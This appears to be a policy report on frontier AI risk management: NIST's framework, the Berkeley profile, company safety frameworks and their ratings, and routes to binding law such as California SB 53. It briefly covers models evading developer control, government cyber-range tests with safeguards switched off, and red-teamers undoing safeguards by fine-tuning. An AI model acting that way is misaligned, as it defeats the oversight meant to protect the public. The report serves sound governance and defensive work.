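# Risk-Management Guidance for Frontier AI Developers and How It Can Become Binding Law

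## Guidance, standards and law: who does what

Risk management for frontier AI means identifying in advance how a highly capable AI model could harm the public, judging how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reducing the risk to a level that somebody has decided to accept. Researchers, government institutes and industry groups have written detailed advice on how to do this. Most of this advice is guidance, which nobody has a legal duty to follow. Governments that want developers to follow it can use several legal tools, most of which have applied to older hazardous industries for years. The choice of tool determines who can change the rules later and who decides how much risk is too much.

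### Frontier models and severe harm

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. That definition is awkward for a law because it changes with the technology, and a company needs to know before it starts training whether the law applies. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), available in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses a numerical threshold instead. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is fairly easy to apply but goes out of date, so the state's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definition.

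Severe harm is harm to the public on the scale of many deaths, very large economic loss or the disabling of critical infrastructure such as the power supply. SB 53 uses a narrower term, "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes a thousand small, unconnected frauds, because they are not a single incident, and it counts a blackout only by the deaths, injuries and property losses that result.

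The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, it reported that a model had for the first time completed a range with a small, weakly defended network. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both compromised it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

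In practice, attackers were still exploiting known weaknesses, though the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Neither finding is a case of severe harm, but they suggest that both the capability and the number of people using it are growing, which is a reason to manage the risk before a disaster happens.

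### The risk-management cycle

The ordinary method for managing risk is older than frontier AI, and its best-known version is the international standard ISO 31000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses an adapted form of it. An organization first sets the scope (which system it is dealing with, who will use it and for what) and the criteria (how much risk it will accept). It then identifies risks by listing their sources, the events that could follow, the controls already in place and the consequences. Next, it analyzes the risks by gathering information and estimating how severe and how likely each consequence is. It evaluates each risk by comparing those estimates with the criteria and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organization treats the risk until it is. The organization monitors risks throughout and returns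 to an earlier step when something changes.

OpenAI went through much of this cycle with its Astra model. Like other frontier developers, the company has its own safety framework, a document describing how it will assess and limit severe risks. The framework sets risk thresholds in advance, which are levels of risk or capability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. A model can reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks by, for example, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. The framework thus covers two steps of the cycle, setting criteria and identifying the risk. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran preliminary tests (analysis) and concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level (evaluation). It then expanded its testing of the safeguards and security controls (part of treatment)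 and continued to assess the model (monitoring).

OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was under the threshold, though it had not shown that Astra was over it either. The company chose both the threshold and this burden of proof, and another developer might choose differently.

A law that borrows the word "risk" from standards needs to use it carefully, because standards define it differently. In ISO 31000, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues rely on Guide 51 because of this focus on harm, and they leave out forms of risk treatment that do not themselves reduce harm, such as transferring a risk to somebody else. A developer that bought insurance against lawsuits, for example, would treat a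 risk to its own objectives but leave the public as exposed as before. If a statute required only "risk management in line with recognized standards", buying such insurance might be enough to comply, at least on paper.

### Who writes what

Guidance is voluntary, and anyone can write it. Government institutes, universities, trade associations and companies all do. A standard is a specification that a standards body has agreed through its formal process, and it is also voluntary unless a law makes it binding. A statute is a law that the legislature enacts, and a regulation is a rule that a government agency issues under a power the legislature has given it. Only statutes and regulations can by themselves impose a binding requirement, which is a duty that a regulator or court can enforce by punishing a breach or ordering it corrected.

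Workplace safety in the United States has all these layers. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) by statute in 1970 to set and enforce rules for protecting workers. OSHA calls its rules "standards", although they are regulations, which often causes confusion. Making one involves seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years, according to speakers at a 2022 workshop summarized in *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023). The same speakers said that OSHA does not aim for novelty and that consensus bodies play a critical part in creating its rules. The slow pace of rulemaking is a large part of the case for borrowing an existing document. By comparison, AI models beat AISI's easy cyber range and its hardest one about eight months apart.

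The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is the national measurement institute of the United States and part of the Department of Commerce. It publishes technical guidance, including the AI Risk Management Framework, and helps other agencies use standards. It has no control over what those agencies do with the standards, according to Standards Portal, an information site on the subject.

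The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many computing standards together under the label ISO/IEC. ISO alone has more than 24,000 standards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the two bodies' existing standards on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023, mainly concern narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and the European Commission can ask them to write standards to support EU legislation.

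### The American preference for consensus standards

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* limits US agencies' choice among these sources. Under the Act, all federal agencies "shall use" technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies. An agency may depart from this requirement where compliance would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but its head must send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies.

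The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) contains the working instructions for agencies. To count as a voluntary consensus body, an organization must open its process to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, follow fair procedures, hear appeals, and decide by consensus, defined as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The definition of a standard includes management practices, so a procedure for managing risk can qualify. Under the circular, an agency should take part in a consensus body's work, or at least follow it, instead of writing its own standard if the body is likely to publish something suitable in time. Agencies should also prefer performance standards, which state the required result but leave the method open, to prescriptive ones.

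The preference for consensus standards is weaker than "shall use" suggests, because each agency judges for itself whether using one would be "impractical", and OMB defines that word to include cases where the standard would be inadequate or less useful than another. The agency must then report what it did, and NIST collects the reports. NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) is the latest in a series that began in 1997. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may use another kind of standard or write its own.

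For frontier AI, that last exception probably matters more than the rule. A company's safety framework is not a consensus standard, because one company wrote it. A guide by a group of researchers is not one either, unless a body with open membership and an appeals process adopts it. The policy also applies only to the executive branch, so Congress can write any document into a statute.

### Five routes from guidance to legal force

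Guidance can gain legal force in five ways:

1. Incorporation by reference: a law or rule makes an outside document binding by citing it.
2. Accepted means of compliance: a regulator recognizes the guidance as one way, though not the only way, to meet a legal duty.
3. Publish-and-follow duty: the law requires a developer to publish its own safety framework and keep to it.
4. Approved industry standard: an industry-based body writes a standard, which becomes binding when a regulator approves it.
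5. Evidence of due care in court: when a court asks whether a company took reasonable precautions, the company's record of following or ignoring recognized guidance helps to answer the question.

Incorporation by reference has the most direct effect, but it ties the law to one edition of a document. *Incorporation by Reference* (Office of the Federal Register, 2018) describes the US procedure. An agency has to cite the exact edition and tell readers that the publication is a requirement. Later revisions do not count, so a private body cannot change federal law by revising its own text, and the old edition remains in force until the agency amends the rule. OMB asks agencies to review such references every three to five years, which is a long time in AI, or sooner for urgent matters of health and safety or to keep up with technology.

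An agency ordinarily cannot make its own guidance binding by incorporating it by reference, because the Director of the Federal Register presumes that an agency's own publications are unsuitable for incorporation. An incorporated document must also be reasonably available to the people it affects, which is contentious when a standards body sells its standards. Some commenters on OMB's revision wanted every incorporated standard to be free online. OMB replied that defining "reasonably available" was not its job, and gave agencies a list of factors to weigh, including the price of a copy.

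A single statute can combine routes. Under SB 53, developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. That office may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if the document is about as strict as the state's own rules or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the document then complies with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the document's standards, and violates state law if it falls short. Non-binding federal guidance would thus become binding on a company in California for as long as the company kept its declaration in place.

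### The usual division of labor

In the usual account of regulation, legislators decide what the law must prevent and whom it covers, and standards bodies decide how to prevent it. The 1995 Act follows this pattern, treating standards as "a means to carry out policy objectives" that the agencies determine. OMB's circular reserves to agencies the decisions on acceptable risk, due care, the level of protection and the balance between risk and cost, and recommends consensus standards for such things as test methods and sampling procedures. This division makes sense for most products, because engineers know best how to test a valve but have no special authority to decide how many deaths from bad valves a country should accept.

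For frontier AI, it is harder to separate deciding what to prevent from managing risk, because the risk-management cycle starts with setting the criteria for acceptable risk. If a law only requires developers to follow the cycle, each developer sets its own criteria, and companies decide what to prevent without any legislator having openly chosen to let them. SB 53 partly does this. The legislature defined catastrophic risk and the developers the law covers, but each large developer defines the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose such a risk.

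There is a decent argument for leaving thresholds to developers. They know their own models best, and a cyber threshold that a legislature had written around the tests of April 2026 might have been out of date by December. But a capability threshold rests on both empirical and less objective factors. How well a model may do on a hacking test before its developer has to hold it back depends on what the test measures and on how much danger the public should bear in exchange for the model's benefits. Under a sensible rule of thumb in OMB's circular, agencies can ordinarily give less scrutiny to primarily empirical standards for measurement and testing than to standards that rest on less objective factors.

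The "how" is also unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, so a standards body may find little agreed practice to write down. Existing cases can partly show whether the usual division between guidance, standards and law survives these difficulties. Nuclear power, the electricity grid and offshore drilling have all had to divide the same decisions, and the EU and California have begun to do so for AI. A stricter test is to draft one recommendation as law by each of the five routes and see who ends up deciding what.

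## The Berkeley profile: risk-management guidance written for frontier developers

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley wrote some of the most detailed public guidance for frontier developers. They started from a general NIST framework and added what they thought it lacked on severe harm. The guidance is voluntary, but the researchers want governments to make guidance of this kind compulsory. Whether that would work depends largely on how precisely the guidance specifies what developers should do.

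### NIST's framework and its four functions

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for any organization that develops or uses AI. The framework divides the work into four functions. Map means identifying the risks of an AI system in the setting where people will use it. Measure means rating the system on qualities such as safety, security and fairness. Manage means deciding which risks to deal with first, and whether to avoid, reduce or accept each one. Govern covers the policies, roles and responsibilities an organization needs to carry out the other three. Map, Measure and Manage correspond roughly to identifying, analyzing and treating risks in the ISO 31000 cycle.

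NIST splits each function into numbered subcategories and publishes more detailed suggestions in a companion Playbook. Under subcategory Map 1.5, for example, an organization sets and documents its own risk tolerance. Where catastrophic risks are present, the framework recommends that development and deployment "cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage them, but a developer would still need to know how to recognize such a risk. According to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026), an unofficial guide, version 1.0 was still the published version in April 2026, although a revision was under way.

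### What "actionable" means

While NIST was drafting the framework, it indicated that catastrophic risks were a challenge and that it wanted "actionable guidance that is broadly adoptable". Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) tried to supply such guidance in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They assumed that NIST might not have the resources to write in-depth guidance on catastrophic risk, so they drafted short passages that NIST could copy. They also offered the paper as a supplement for people using the framework, and last revised it in February 2023, a month after NIST released version 1.0.

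The paper lists criteria that guidance had to meet to be recommended for version 1.0. The guidance had to be clear and easy to use, which reviewers and test users would confirm. It could not impose unreasonable costs or limits on beneficial innovation. Developers had to be able to use it at the main stages of an AI system's life, from design to decommissioning. It also had to fit the EU's draft AI Act, businesses' existing risk-management systems, and existing standards from bodies such as NIST and ISO.

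The last main criterion was that someone could check whether a developer had followed the guidance. Ideally, a developer would measure risk by estimating the probability and size of the harm. This is often impossible for new and catastrophic risks, so Barrett and colleagues instead accepted documentation of what the developer did, detailed enough for an auditor to verify. An auditor may not know how likely a model is to help with a biological attack, but can still check whether the developer looked for ways it could.

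The paper's guidance on misuse shows the intended level of detail. A "misuse case" is a way that an attacker or an ordinary user could misuse a system, deliberately or by accident. Developers should look for such cases at every major stage, including data collection and testing, and should involve their security staff. They should list the cases, note whether each is an attack on the AI system or a use of the system to attack somebody else, and then add them to their risk assessments.

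This meaning of "actionable" suits law well because an enforcer must be able to prove a breach, but a developer can document a bad risk assessment as thoroughly as a good one. The criteria also excluded subjects on which nobody yet had good methods, so some of the most worrying risks of frontier models received the least guidance. For example, measuring whether a system could repeatedly improve its own abilities and whether its behavior matches its designers' goals were put on a list for future work.

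### An impact scale and a blackout

To help developers rate possible harms, Barrett and colleagues adapted a scale from NIST SP 800-30, a guide to assessing risks to information systems. They kept the scale's five levels almost word for word.

| Level | Effect | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Negligible | Hardly any harm |
| Low | Limited | An organization works noticeably less well; minor damage, financial loss or harm to individuals |
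| Moderate | Serious | An organization works much less well; significant damage, loss or harm, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | An organization cannot perform a primary function; major damage or financial loss; deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic effects | More than one effect of the kind described under High |

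The effects may fall on the organization, other organizations, individuals, or the "Nation or society as a whole", where the original had only "Nation". The Berkeley profile also adds factors that could make the consequences catastrophic for society, including the same failure occurring across several critical services at once, a model with many dangerous uses beyond its intended one, and a system that pursues a badly specified goal.

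Suppose criminals use a frontier model to break into the control systems of a regional power company in winter. Half a million homes lose power for four days and 30 people die, most of them dependent on electric medical equipment. A developer rating this scenario before release would count the power company's inability to perform its primary function as a High effect on another organization, and the deaths as a High effect on individuals. Two High effects give the scenario a rating of Very high.

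The scenario would get the same rating if 30,000 people died. Read literally, the scale rates a single death as High and one death plus one ruined company as Very high. By contrast, 30 deaths alone would not meet California's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer can use the scale to identify scenarios that deserve a closer look, but a legislature could not use its top level to mark the point where the state should step in.

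Later work from Berkeley partly addresses this problem. Berkeley's 2025 guidance suggests that after using the scale, developers should consider estimating deaths or lost years of healthy life, because some scenarios could be orders of magnitude worse than others. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. Neither method gives the probability of a blackout. The 2022 paper simply advises developers not to ignore a scenario because its probability is unknown, especially if the harm could be severe.

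### From a paper for NIST to a profile for developers

In NIST's vocabulary, a "profile" adapts one of its frameworks to a particular industry or problem. NIST had already written one on ransomware for its Cybersecurity Framework, and the 2022 paper urged it to write another for general-purpose AI. The Berkeley group then published its own, version 1.0, in 2023. Version 1.1 followed in January 2025 as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, by Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025). Foundation models are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The profile treats frontier models as the largest and most capable foundation models.

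Version 1.1 of the Profile was the first annual update, according to *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, published by CITRIS, a University of California research institute involved in the work. A second update would have been due around the start of 2026 but does not seem to have appeared. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the Berkeley center behind the Profile published a separate 67-page profile in February 2026 for AI agents, which act with some independence.

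The Profile is mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. It covers research projects and models a company plans to use only internally, because anyone with access to such a model could misuse it. It also covers models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make the model work. Companies that build products on somebody else's model need only parts of the guidance, and developers of small, single-purpose systems can ignore it, so most of the burden stays with a few large companies.

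Barrett and colleagues arrange their advice under NIST's subcategories and single out nine steps as the minimum:

1. Before each major decision to develop or deploy a model, check or update the work on the other steps (Manage 1.1).
2. Take responsibility for the risks that your organization is best placed to assess and manage (Govern 2.1).
3. Set thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks (Map 1.5).
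4. Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts (Map 1.1).
5. Identify whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1).
6. Use red teams, who attack or probe the model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses (Measure 1.1).
7. Keep track of important risks even if you cannot yet measure them (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
8. Reduce risks throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits and gradual increases in scale (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
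9. Report risk factors to the people who need to know, including regulators, users and affected communities (Govern 4.2).

The Berkeley profile also recommends that developers document which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. It advises them to publish much of this documentation but allows them to withhold details that would help attackers, especially if auditors can see those details.

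The profile gives much more specific instructions for several steps. Red teams should test an early version of the model before further training has changed its behavior, and then test the final version, because that training can introduce new weaknesses. If a developer plans to release the weights, testers should also try to undo the model's safeguards through further training, as a hostile user could. The developer should first offer the model without releasing its weights, and release them only after enough time has passed without substantial harm. The developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so it cannot reverse a mistaken release.

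### Who decides when to stop

Map 1.5 matters most for severe harm, because it determines when a developer has to stop. Under the Profile, thresholds should prevent inadequately mitigated risks that have a "substantial probability" of severe outcomes. They can be numbers, descriptions or both, and should reflect what society finds unacceptable as well as the company's own tolerance. For example, a developer should not build or release an agent that can cause physical or psychological harm if there is a substantial chance it will disregard human intentions in ways that nobody can adequately prevent or detect.

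For models whose abilities may surprise their developers, the Berkeley profile suggests a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold. Such margins are common in engineering, but Map 1.5 gives no size for the margin and no figure for "substantial", so two developers could follow the step in good faith and stop at very different points.

Raman and colleagues, who belong to the same Berkeley center, go further and propose thresholds for eight types of risk. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful to a malicious user than existing sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. It crosses the threshold for cyber operations if, among other things, it has enough expertise and ingenuity to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. They set the thresholds low because estimates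 of risk are so uncertain, but not as low as the smallest detectable increase in ability, since that would discourage developers from testing carefully.

The cyber threshold is low enough that the OpenAI models that beat AISI's hardest cyber range would probably cross it, at least with their safeguards off. Raman and colleagues say that crossing a threshold may call for stronger risk management rather than an immediate halt. That leaves the developer to decide which safeguards are enough. Some of the sample wording also contains "x%" and "y%" where a regulator would need figures.

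Raman and colleagues insist that industry should not set those figures alone. They argue that tolerance for risk differs between sectors and countries, and that infrastructure damage a rich country could recover from might be catastrophic elsewhere. They cite a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. In their proposal, public authorities decide how much harm is tolerable, and each developer must show with evidence that its model stays within the limit. This is a much bigger change than making Map 1.5 compulsory, which would still let each company choose its own threshold.

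### Trial applications

The Berkeley group tried out version 1.0 on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The group rated the developer's fulfillment of each step as High, Medium or Low, or as Unclear if it found too little information (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*). It used only public information and applied the guidance after the fact, whereas a developer would apply it while building the model. For version 1.1, the group published a separate set of trials that included newer models.

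The method shows that outsiders can use the guidance as a checklist for judging developers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce it. But outsiders may be unable to distinguish a developer that skipped a step from one that took it without publishing anything about it. A regulator with the power to demand internal documents could tell them apart.

The ratings also measure only whether developers followed the guidance. A developer could score High on red-teaming and still miss the model capability that later caused a disaster. Testing whether the guidance works would require comparing outcomes when developers followed it with outcomes when they did not, and four retrospective ratings cannot provide that comparison.

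### The case for making it compulsory

In their 2022 paper, Barrett and colleagues already described NIST's framework as "soft law", meaning norms that nobody imposes but that companies have reasons to follow. One reason is that courts or insurers may expect a company to have made reasonable use of the framework as part of due care, as they may with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Another is that governments sometimes turn soft guidance into "hard law", for example by requiring an industry to comply with a particular standard. Colorado and Texas have moved some way in this direction. The unofficial guide to NIST's framework lists provisions in both states that refer to compliance with the framework as a safe harbor, a form of legal protection.

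By December 2023 the group was directly asking for binding law. Barrett and colleagues recommended that policymakers extend the standards for general-purpose AI, including procedures for evaluating models and criteria for unacceptable risk. They also recommended making those standards mandatory for developers and giving regulators enough authority and money to enforce them. According to CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards*, the group's policy brief also called for sufficient evaluation of models before release and for penalties.

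Their main argument is that voluntary commitments last only as long as a company's leaders support them. They wrote soon after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive and reinstated him within days, and they cited the upheaval as evidence that such commitments are fragile. Common practices also reduce the disadvantage a careful developer may face in competing with a careless one when safety work is costly and optional. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it supports binding rules in general and does not show that these particular steps are the right ones to impose.

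Barrett's own account of how guidance and law should meet is consistent with that doubt. *Future Proof?* (Barrett, 2023) contrasts the EU, which began with a law and left many important details to standards still unwritten, with NIST, which began with voluntary practices. Barrett expects the two approaches to converge on standards. On this view, the Profile is a possible basis for a standard, and a standards body or legislature would still have to decide which parts deserve legal force.

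### Three objections, and the problem of age

An obvious criticism of the Profile is its length. Its main tables fill nearly 60 pages, include many excerpts from NIST's own documents, and often send the reader to another subcategory. The Profile allows developers to treat the nine steps as a minimum, and it comes with a short Quick Guide. It also predicts that the heaviest costs will fall on the few companies that build the largest models, for which 60 pages is hardly a burden. Length is a bigger problem for legislators, because fitting the nine steps into a statute would mean leaving out the instructions that make them precise.

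A more serious objection is that the guidance is too general. The step on risk reduction calls for controls "as appropriate", and a company accused of breaking such a rule could dispute what was appropriate. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2022 that great detail for one industry can make guidance unusable in others, and in 2023 they wrote that risk management is not "one-size-fits-all". They also concede that best practice for these models is still young. These are reasonable grounds for keeping voluntary advice general, since a sensible company can interpret it for itself, but they do not help a regulator facing a company that would rather not comply. Barrett and colleagues' first recommendation is to add evaluation procedures and criteria for unacceptable risk, which suggests that they do not think the existing standards are ready to become binding.

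The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has tested the guidance against outcomes. Barrett and colleagues say they relied on published research, industry practice, outside comments and "ultimately our own judgment". More than 100 people contributed feedback to version 1.0, which probably made it clearer and more practical but cannot show that it prevents harm. Some of the advice comes from what companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were already doing, which is good evidence that developers can follow it but much weaker evidence that following it is enough. Barrett and colleagues reply that the guidance is imperfect, that they will keep revising it, and that it is only one small part of what society needs.

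It would be unfair to demand proof from disasters that the guidance works, since it exists to prevent them, but researchers could test individual steps. For example, they could give a red team a model with a known dangerous ability and see whether the team finds it. Until there is more evidence of this kind, the case for the Profile rests mostly on expert judgment and the success of similar methods in other industries.

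The Profile's criteria include that guidance should remain usable for the next ten years. Yet version 1.1 postpones most guidance on agents because the technology was "in its early stages". Less than two years later, models were breaking into well-defended simulated networks on their own. Barrett suggests keeping the main principles stable and having standards refer to other resources that authors can update. This works well for voluntary guidance, but incorporating a standard by reference would tie US law to a single edition.

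## Company safety frameworks compared with established risk management

While the Berkeley group was writing guidance for frontier developers, the developers were writing their own safety frameworks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI regulation in California, New York and the EU. If a law only holds companies to their frameworks, it can require no more than the companies wrote down. Comparing the frameworks with practice in older industries therefore helps show how demanding such a law can be.

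### From one framework to twelve

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a company safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the twelve frameworks that existed by then, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. At least six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026).

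Most of the frameworks are based on if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, tests its models, and adds safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs strong safeguards before OpenAI releases it, while a Critical model needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

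METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each common element.

| Element | What it means | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that tries to bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | Set times for testing, such as before release | 9 |
| Model security | Protecting the model's weights from theft | 11 |
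| Deployment safeguards | Preventing users from misusing dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When to hold back a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When to stop building one | 8 |

All twelve frameworks also included some form of oversight and a plan for updates. They most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but Cohere's framework mostly concerned more ordinary harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination.

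The count is generous because it can include elements that commit a company to very little. For example, METR listed xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, but the closest to a firm commitment that Stelling and colleagues found in xAI's framework was that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

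### Sixty-five criteria from older industries

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure how much each framework committed its company to do. They took their 65 criteria from an earlier paper in which some of them had adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One criterion, for instance, requires a framework to state the greatest risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons.

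On most criteria, the researchers gave each framework one of seven scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The other seven scored between 8% (Cohere) and 18% (Microsoft and Amazon), and the median for all twelve was 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced.

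| Group of criteria | Highest company score | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |

The last column gives the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best provision in any framework for each criterion. It would score 51% overall, nearly three times the median. Its 28% for risk analysis must be too low, however. OpenAI also scored 28%, but it scored 10% on a criterion about security levels for which G42 scored 90%, so a company that copied G42's provision there and OpenAI's elsewhere would beat OpenAI. Correcting the error would also raise the 51% slightly.

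The wide gap in governance suggests that most companies have not adopted existing methods. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, dedicated risk officers and internal auditors. Among the twelve AI developers, only G42 had a proper management committee for risk, and only Anthropic came close to having an executive risk officer. As Stelling and colleagues suggest, risk analysis is more likely than governance to need methods that nobody has invented yet.

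The frameworks were strongest on how to decide whether to go ahead with a model, and nine of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. Some also described security in detail. Amazon's devoted nearly three pages to it and named the encryption standards the company uses, probably because computer security is a mature field with many existing practices to draw on.

The companies' safety frameworks were very weak on unfamiliar dangers. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for processes to discover new kinds of risk, and the other four scored 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and companies mostly described research they were doing or hoped to do. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

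### How much harm, and how likely

The frameworks also fail to define how much risk is acceptable. A few companies do describe the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. A cyberattack on a power grid that killed 200 people would exceed xAI's threshold and meet California's statutory definition of catastrophic risk, if the model's role met the other conditions, but it could fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

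None of the companies states what probability of such a disaster it would consider unacceptable. Without one, a tolerance for harm is hard to apply, because no safeguard reduces the chance of disaster to zero and a developer has to decide when it is small enough. Other industries set numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration sets that limit, rather than individual companies. In Britain's nuclear industry, an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

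### Documents and conduct

Like the Berkeley group's trial ratings, these scores are based on published documents, so they don't reflect precautions a developer doesn't disclose. Developers can also get credit for promises they don't keep. In its framework, xAI promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. The promise would have helped xAI's score even though the company didn't publish the card.

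The scores also don't measure how good a promised process is. A company could earn most of the marks by defining a threshold clearly, even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model fell below it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Ratings based on wider evidence can therefore differ considerably. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Meta scored slightly higher in the SaferAI study because its framework made more explicit commitments. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leaders in model capabilities. Smaller developers may have good ideas that the leaders should copy, but they may also find it easier to make ambitious commitments when they are less likely to have to keep them.

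### What standards have that frameworks lack

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a paper by an Oxford-led group, compares five frameworks with international standards instead of scoring them. It covers the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta at each stage of the risk-management cycle. The standards are ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 and a standard for medical devices. The main finding is that the frameworks give fairly concrete instructions for what to do at a threshold but seldom explain why the threshold is where it is.

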